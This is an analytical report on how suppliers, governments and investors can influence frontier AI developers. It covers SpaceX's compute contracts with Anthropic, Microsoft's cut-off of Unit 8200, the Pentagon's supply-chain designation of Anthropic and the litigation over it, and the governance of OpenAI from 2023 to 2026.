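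It is also much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the two contracts could end from late April and late June 2027, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts the dates at early April and the end of May. (The two presumably count from different days of the month.) If an Anthropic model caused serious harm in December 2026, SpaceX would have to keep supplying Anthropic until spring, unless the contracts contain a faster remedy that neither company has disclosed. To respond to dangerous behaviour, a supplier would need a right to suspend service within hours.

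The clause is better suited to bargaining over price. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argued in November 2026 that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same capacity at two or three times the rent. Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reports Musk's reply that the clause applies to both companies and that SpaceX's revenue would drop if compute became cheap.

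Each side can therefore count on much less than the headline sum. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, finds that the May terms bind either company to about $3.8 billion, or three months at the full rate, out of a nominal $45 billion. Musk's account of a 180-day minimum would double that. Under the enlarged agreements, three months' notice after the initial periods is worth about $9.3 billion of a possible $120.5 billion.

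### How much Anthropic would lose, and what moving would cost

SpaceX accounts for 26% of the total value of Anthropic's main cloud contracts, but it would receive a larger share of the payments in 2027. Based on the amended filing, Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's longer-term commitments to other suppliers will cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026. Ten months at the full rate would cost $31 billion and a full year $37 billion, so SpaceX would receive between 40% and 45% of the combined payments. These figures measure spending and exclude short-term purchases, so SpaceX's share of the actual computing could be rather different. Still, few companies could lose a supplier of that size without cutting back.

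In June, the research firm PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion (Rolfes 2026, *Anthropic*). That covers duplicate capacity during the move, reconfiguring Anthropic's systems, and the penalty for slower responses to customers. At the rent Anthropic was then paying, the estimate equals two and a half to four months of payments to SpaceX.

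The rent has since risen about two and a half times. If moving costs rose in proportion, which is only a guess, they would now be about $7 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic could pay that from the $131.8 billion it held in September. If Palihapitiya's scenario came true, doubling the rent would cost Anthropic an extra $3.1 billion a month, and tripling it an extra $6.2 billion. Moving would then pay for itself in between five weeks and four months, provided Anthropic found replacement chips at the old price.

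That proviso is the weak point, because Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead and SpaceX can leave in three months. Anthropic has made the technical side of moving fairly easy. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, its own software spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. SpaceX's chips are Nvidia's, which many other providers also rent out. But another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned capacity depends on partners' financing, buildings or approvals, or on contracts that somebody can end, and Cape Fear Advisors expects only $4.3 billion of it by September 2027. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months. Anthropic would probably survive a withdrawal, but with rationing for its customers or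 slower research for some time.

The threat is therefore serious as a matter of capacity. Its weakness lies in the supplier's reasons for using it.

### A landlord with a rival model

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic but also competes with it. One paragraph of SpaceX's prospectus, reproduced by Willison (2026), describes renting capacity to Anthropic and training Grok 5 at Colossus II. If SpaceX took back the chips and announced that Claude had become dangerous, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had acted for safety or commercial reasons. Even a sincere announcement could help Grok. Because the companies compete, Anthropic would also be unwise to show SpaceX the internal test results needed to judge harm fairly.

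For now, SpaceX has a financial interest in continuing to serve Anthropic. IBTimes UK reports that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The chips could run Grok instead, but SpaceX rented them out because Grok did not have enough users to keep them busy. If it withdrew service, SpaceX would have to find another customer or lose much of its revenue.

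Musk's conduct since May fits that interest. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic. Between May and October the companies amended and enlarged their agreements. By Musk's account in May, SpaceX could have ended the original lease by about November. The new terms commit it into 2027, so SpaceX gave up some of the flexibility his threat depended on. When an unconfirmed note of an analysts' meeting suggested in November that Anthropic would leave by mid-2027, Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that a week later he said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. He was describing a conversation, and no contract has followed. Nobody has reported a cancellation notice from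 either side.

Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He attributed the 20% chance that it would end sooner mainly to Musk's habit of changing his mind. That habit is a risk for Anthropic, but a safety policy can't rely on it, because Musk might as easily change his mind over a lawsuit or a better offer as over a failed test.

Musk's questioning of Anthropic's managers before he signed was probably the most useful thing he did. A supplier has more influence then, because it can refuse without breaking a contract or losing revenue it already depends on. But he published no questions, answers or criteria, and he needed customers for his chips. The published terms don't require Anthropic to do anything for safety in return.

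### How Microsoft came to disable Unit 8200's services

In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft then set up a separate area of its cloud, Azure, for the unit's sensitive work. According to a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, the unit had used this area since 2022 to store millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls a day. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped the army plan air strikes and detain people.

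The investigation appeared on 6 August 2025, and Microsoft opened a review. In September, with the review still under way, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services that the Israeli defence ministry used. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, said it had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Less than two months passed between the article and the withdrawal, whereas SpaceX would have to give Anthropic three months' notice.

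Microsoft could move quickly because it relied on the customer's breach of its terms. Cloud contracts usually include acceptable-use terms, which list what a customer may not do with the service, and a breach can entitle the provider to suspend or end the service. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. GeekWeek's *Microsoft zwolnił szefa w Izraelu. Chmura Azure inwigilowała Palestyńczyków* reports that the company found patterns of use that conflicted with its terms of service.

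Withdrawing service on a stated ground like this has advantages over withdrawing it without giving a reason. The customer can know the rule in advance, the provider has to explain its decision, and the response can be proportionate to the violation. Microsoft switched off particular services but kept other business with the Israeli military, whereas SpaceX's 90-day notice would end its whole agreement with Anthropic.

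### What Microsoft could and could not inspect

The law firm Covington & Burling finished the outside review in June 2026 and confirmed the findings of the previous September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that the firm and Microsoft examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the stored material. Microsoft said its customers' privacy required this limit.

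Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry used, in which country, and which AI services it ran, but not that the files were phone calls or whose calls they were. Journalists learned that from sources inside the unit, and Microsoft's records then made their account credible enough to act on. Proposals for monitoring AI training would similarly have cloud providers examine customers' usage but not their content.

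Somebody at Microsoft may have known more, since documents and interviews in the investigation suggested that Microsoft staff had worked closely with military contractors, in some cases daily, to design security for the system. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's headquarters had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough about how the ministry used the company's products. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management. Evidently, employees in different parts of a provider know different things about a customer, and those who know a large customer best may have the least reason to report what they know.

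The precedent is mildly encouraging for the oversight of AI developers, because a provider does not have to read a developer's code to enforce a rule about what the developer does. It could act on a published incident report, a whistleblower's documents or an outside evaluator's findings, and check them against its own records. But someone else has to discover the problem first, and Unit 8200 had used the system for about three years before the newspapers described it.

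### What the employees achieved

Microsoft employees had protested for months before the article appeared. A group called No Azure for Apartheid staged sit-ins and encampments and demanded that the company cut its ties with Israel. In April 2025 an employee interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, at the company's 50th anniversary celebration. Microsoft fired that employee and another protester.

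Microsoft said it opened its review because of the Guardian's allegations, and it acted once it had evidence of a specific breach. Legal exposure also mattered, since some of the data was stored on European servers. The protests did not end the service on their own, but they probably made the allegations harder for the company to ignore. Because all three pressures were present at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

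The withdrawal fell well short of what the protesters wanted. In July 2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026). Microsoft did give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology, and it promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies. Those checks could matter more than the withdrawal, because they apply before a customer has built anything on Azure.

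### A customer that could move

The Israeli army already had alternatives in Google and Amazon, which supply the Israeli state under a programme called Nimbus. Microsoft is not part of Nimbus, and GeekWeek reports that the army uses the other two companies' services without hindrance. Press reports also said that Unit 8200 had moved its recordings to another provider, in which case Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

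Unit 8200 could get around Microsoft's withdrawal because any large cloud can store recordings, and the unit mainly needed time to copy the files and rebuild its tools. If SpaceX withdrew its service, Anthropic would be short of computing power for months, because it would have to find hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, already installed and powered, in a market where most such chips are rented out.

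SpaceX is hard to replace because Anthropic needs so much capacity. The same need has made Anthropic SpaceX's largest customer, so SpaceX is unlikely to withdraw. Microsoft had no comparable dependence on one military unit. A supplier that could badly damage a frontier developer by withdrawing would usually lose a lot of revenue by doing so.

Acceptable-use terms could reduce that problem a little by settling the conditions before any money is paid. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can already be ended if one side commits a serious breach and does not correct it. If such a contract required the developer to have an independent laboratory test each new model before release, a missed test would be an obvious breach. The provider could establish it without seeing the model, and the developer would have a chance to correct it before losing any chips. The provider would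 still have to be willing to enforce the term, and the developer would prefer to sign with a competing provider that left it out.

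## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Anthropic is also a supplier that sets its own terms. Its usage policy barred the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk and told every company that does business with the military to stop dealing with it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military, so the order threatened most of Anthropic's computing and some of its capital.

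### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Both of Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude applied throughout. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

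Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law predated what AI now makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

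Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

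The paperwork followed the posts. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, one business day later. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Within two days, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed, with a 180-day deadline.

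### Two statutes and a post

Hegseth's formal designation relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security, is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

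Both laws concern what goes into the government's own systems. A company that writes targeting software for the Pentagon might have to take Claude out of that software, but it could still sell hospitals a product that uses Claude. Hegseth's post was not limited to government systems, so it would have stopped Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic merely because Amazon also sells services to the military. The district court called this a secondary boycott, meaning a ban that punishes third parties for dealing with the target.

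| Measure | What it ordered | Would it stop Amazon renting chips to Anthropic? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | No | California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Yes | California court blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Exclusion from national security systems | No | California court struck it down |
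| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | No | In force; appeals court upheld it |

The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban on all dealings, and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant it literally. But he never withdrew it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. The district court also pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without legal authority, because it has wide discretion over whom it hires and could quietly pass over companies that kept dealing with Anthropic.

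### How much computing the ban would have reached

Anthropic's main cloud contracts as of October 2026 give an idea of what was at stake. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for 55% of the contracts' total value. Including SpaceX, which launches military satellites, raises the share to 81%, although Anthropic signed its lease with SpaceX only in May. Nscale and Lambda account for the rest. They could have kept serving Anthropic if they had no military business, but they could not have replaced the others.

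Losing the Pentagon as a customer mattered little by comparison. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

A lasting ban would have put pressure on the large cloud providers to drop Anthropic to protect their government business. They could have afforded to, since Anthropic's contracts bring in only a few per cent of their revenue. But by dropping Anthropic, Amazon would have badly damaged a company in which it holds a large stake, so it would have had good reason to challenge the order in court.

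### Supply, funding and sales afterwards

None of the four companies stopped doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had large contracts with it that autumn, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft together bought $21 billion of its shares when it went public in November.

The technology industry also opposed the designation in court. Four trade groups, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed Anthropic in the Industry Trade Associations (2026) brief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief filed by OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacities and another joined by investors such as Omidyar Network. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had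 already ended contracts and frozen partnerships because they did not know which uses of Claude the government would tolerate.

Within weeks, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

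Anthropic's total sales nonetheless grew so fast in the first quarter that by May it was short of chips. The government cited the company's later growth as evidence that the label had done no harm. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, reasonably gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March. The ban on dealings lasted only 27 days, too short a time to show whether Amazon or Google would have complied with a permanent one. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still estimates it lost billions in business from the exclusion, but no court has assessed that figure.

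### Why the Pentagon objected to the limits

The government's best argument is that a software supplier has no obvious right to add its own limits on how the armed forces fight. Congress and the courts set the legal limits, and elected leaders answer for what happens within them. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse, because a commander should not have to call a vendor during an attack.

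Pentagon officials also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic could ask why the Pentagon would not then put those limits in the contract. The Pentagon could reply that the two sides might later disagree about what counts as surveillance or human involvement, and that it did not want a company to decide.

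In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to the military depending on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its software, because commanders then cannot be sure what the software will do.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. They may also justify keeping Claude out of software that other contractors build for the military, which the Pentagon could not do just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic. But they do not justify stopping Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic.

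The court record shows a disagreement over only two limits, but Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications".

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. By the time the California court ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer. The government relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, though the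 Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it.

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. Hegseth had complained in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. They had kept negotiating with Anthropic, and in April they were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, a new model skilled at finding security flaws.

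The section 3252 designation also failed to meet the legal requirements. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage and so did not consider a supplier that openly insists on a contract term an "adversary". The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

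The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during the war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

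The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California result, because it was applying a broader statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. The judges accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but held that section 4713 does not require malice.

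The courts disagreed more directly about retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. That explanation is plausible for the narrow exclusion, since a buyer may well stop using a product whose terms it rejects. It is much less plausible for the ban on all dealings, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude.

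Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

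### Using suppliers to loosen safeguards

Proposals to govern AI through its suppliers usually assume that whoever controls the supply will want developers to be more careful. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove two safeguards, and he threatened Anthropic's business with other companies, as a safety regulator might. He could also have used the Defense Production Act, even though Biden had used it for oversight.

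Anthropic kept both limits despite the threat. The Pentagon had gained more from ordinary bargaining, in which the company gave up most of its other restrictions before the threat. The effect on other developers may be larger. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and any that were considering it have now seen how the government can respond. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open discussion of the technology's risks.

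Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a developer's safety work can also become a ground for excluding its products if training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as a way to "manipulate" it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk. A provider that reserved the right to disable military services used for mass surveillance, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, would seem at least as exposed to that designation.

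The ban on all dealings was the easiest of the four measures to strike down, because no law authorised it. A statute that let officials order cloud providers to cut off an unsafe developer would provide that authority, and a later administration might use it against a developer it considered too cautious. The developer could still bring a constitutional challenge, but the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a prior hearing because a war was about to begin. The statute should therefore allow a cut-off only on narrow grounds, such as a failed safety test, and only after an independent finding and a hearing. Courts would also need to be willing to enforce these limits quickly, since Hegseth went ahead without the separate official's assessment and the explanation to Congress that Section 3252 already required.

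## Investors and the control of OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

The Pentagon tried to influence Anthropic through Anthropic's suppliers. OpenAI's main supplier, Microsoft, was also its largest investor. The extent of Microsoft's influence became clear in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. Two years later, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments from OpenAI while the company was trying to meet a deadline set by another investor, SoftBank.

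### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from Microsoft and others. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, but their duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

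On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The board gave no examples in public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, Courthouse News reports. He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Much of what is publicly known about Microsoft's part in the crisis comes from that lawsuit.

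Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter that threatened to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

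### What Microsoft had instead of a vote

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, but he left OpenAI's in March 2023. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, and testimony from the Musk trial show what Microsoft had in place of a vote:

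- **Cloud supply.** Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and had built a supercomputer for its use alone. A quick move was unlikely, since OpenAI had still been moving its work onto Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began.
- **Unpaid investment.** Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Press reports during the crisis said that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of it was due as computing credit.
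- **Licences.** Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".
- **Jobs.** Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, as Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports. That is more than twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing or withhold the money it had not yet paid. Cutting off the computing would also have damaged Microsoft's own products. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build a second supercomputer for its own researchers.

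Microsoft's job offer seems to have mattered most. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that it "changed the calculus" for the board. California Insider reports that she said Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. Researchers who leave a laboratory usually lose access to its models and chips, but Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models and the chips to run them, so OpenAI's staff could have continued much of their work there.

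The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, which helps explain why so many signed the letter. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Many were also loyal to Altman and had heard little explanation for his removal. The board believed their threat to leave partly because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

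Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. But he acknowledged messages in which he had approved some candidates for OpenAI's new board and vetoed others. Microsoft therefore had some say in who became a director, even though it had no vote.

### What the crisis proves about investor power

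The crisis shows that an investor without votes can influence who runs a developer if it can offer the developer's staff other jobs. Microsoft may not have been able to reverse the dismissal alone. If the employees had been content with Shear, an offer to hire them would have achieved little. Even if Microsoft had stayed neutral, the employees might have gone to other companies, or the threat to the share sale might have changed the board's mind.

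An investor also probably could not use the same kind of power to make a developer safer. Microsoft's job offer let employees keep working with Altman, as they wanted. If Microsoft had instead wanted him dismissed for taking too many risks, while the staff still supported him, the offer would have been useless. Microsoft would have had to threaten OpenAI's computing or funding, which would have considerably harmed Microsoft too.

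Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because of Altman's dismissal and return. It distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. After 15 months it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained control, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI*. MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025) reports that the regulator considered the degree of influence high. The companies changed important terms of the partnership during the inquiry, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, so the finding describes a looser relationship than the one that existed in November 2023.

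### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI's structure limited investors' profits as well as their votes, and reportedly capped Microsoft's share at $92 billion. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity without control over the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, points out that the charity's proposed work had no explicit connection to AI safety.

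In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion, cutting the total to $20 billion, if OpenAI did not change how it divided profits among its investors by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026.

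The restructuring also needed the agreement of two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Either could have sued to block the restructuring.

SoftBank's condition strengthened the attorneys general's position, because OpenAI now stood to lose money if the restructuring missed a deadline. Even an attorney general who sued and eventually lost could have delayed it past that date, so OpenAI had a strong reason to settle. In May 2025, about five weeks after the SoftBank agreement, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from the two attorneys general.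 OpenAI and the attorneys general reached final terms in late October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors provided the other $10 billion of the $40 billion.

Neither state's published terms mention the deadline, so how much it contributed can only be inferred. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, before SoftBank set the condition, and the attorneys general might have obtained much the same result without it. SoftBank had asked for a different division of profits, not for safety measures. But meeting its condition required approval from officials with other aims, who could use the condition for purposes SoftBank had not chosen.

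### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware published a list of commitments, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The terms overlap. The most important for safety are these:

1. The nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them.
2. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
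3. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
4. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receive its safety information. Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
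5. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or control, or in the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.
6. Senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter. If the officials need outside experts to review a major transaction, the nonprofit pays.

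OpenAI also promised to continue reducing risks to teenagers and to keep its headquarters in California. A San Francisco court settles disputes under the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree. The officials can therefore enforce these terms even though SoftBank's money has arrived and they have lost their strongest bargaining position.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. It holds about 26% of the company, and experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* see many ways for the business to end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample. But it also supports Weissman's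 wider point, because the board had full legal authority over Altman and still had to take him back.

The new terms mostly preserve the kind of formal power that failed in 2023. The committee's right to halt a release may be easier to use, because employees are much less likely to resign over a delayed model than over the loss of their chief executive, and a delay wouldn't necessarily threaten their shares. However, the memorandum doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders may not learn how often it intervenes. The nonprofit's board may also give up the special shares that carry its control.

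### How Microsoft's rights changed

On the day Delaware announced its terms, Microsoft (2025) said that it supported the restructuring and had signed a new agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. The two companies amended the agreement six months later (Microsoft, 2026).

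| Microsoft's right | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computing | Exclusive at first, later a right of first refusal | No first refusal, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of services | "Primary" cloud partner |
| Hosting OpenAI's models for other businesses | Exclusive through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI, with some exceptions | New products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI may sell through any |
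| Using OpenAI's models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusively |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Through 2030 | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

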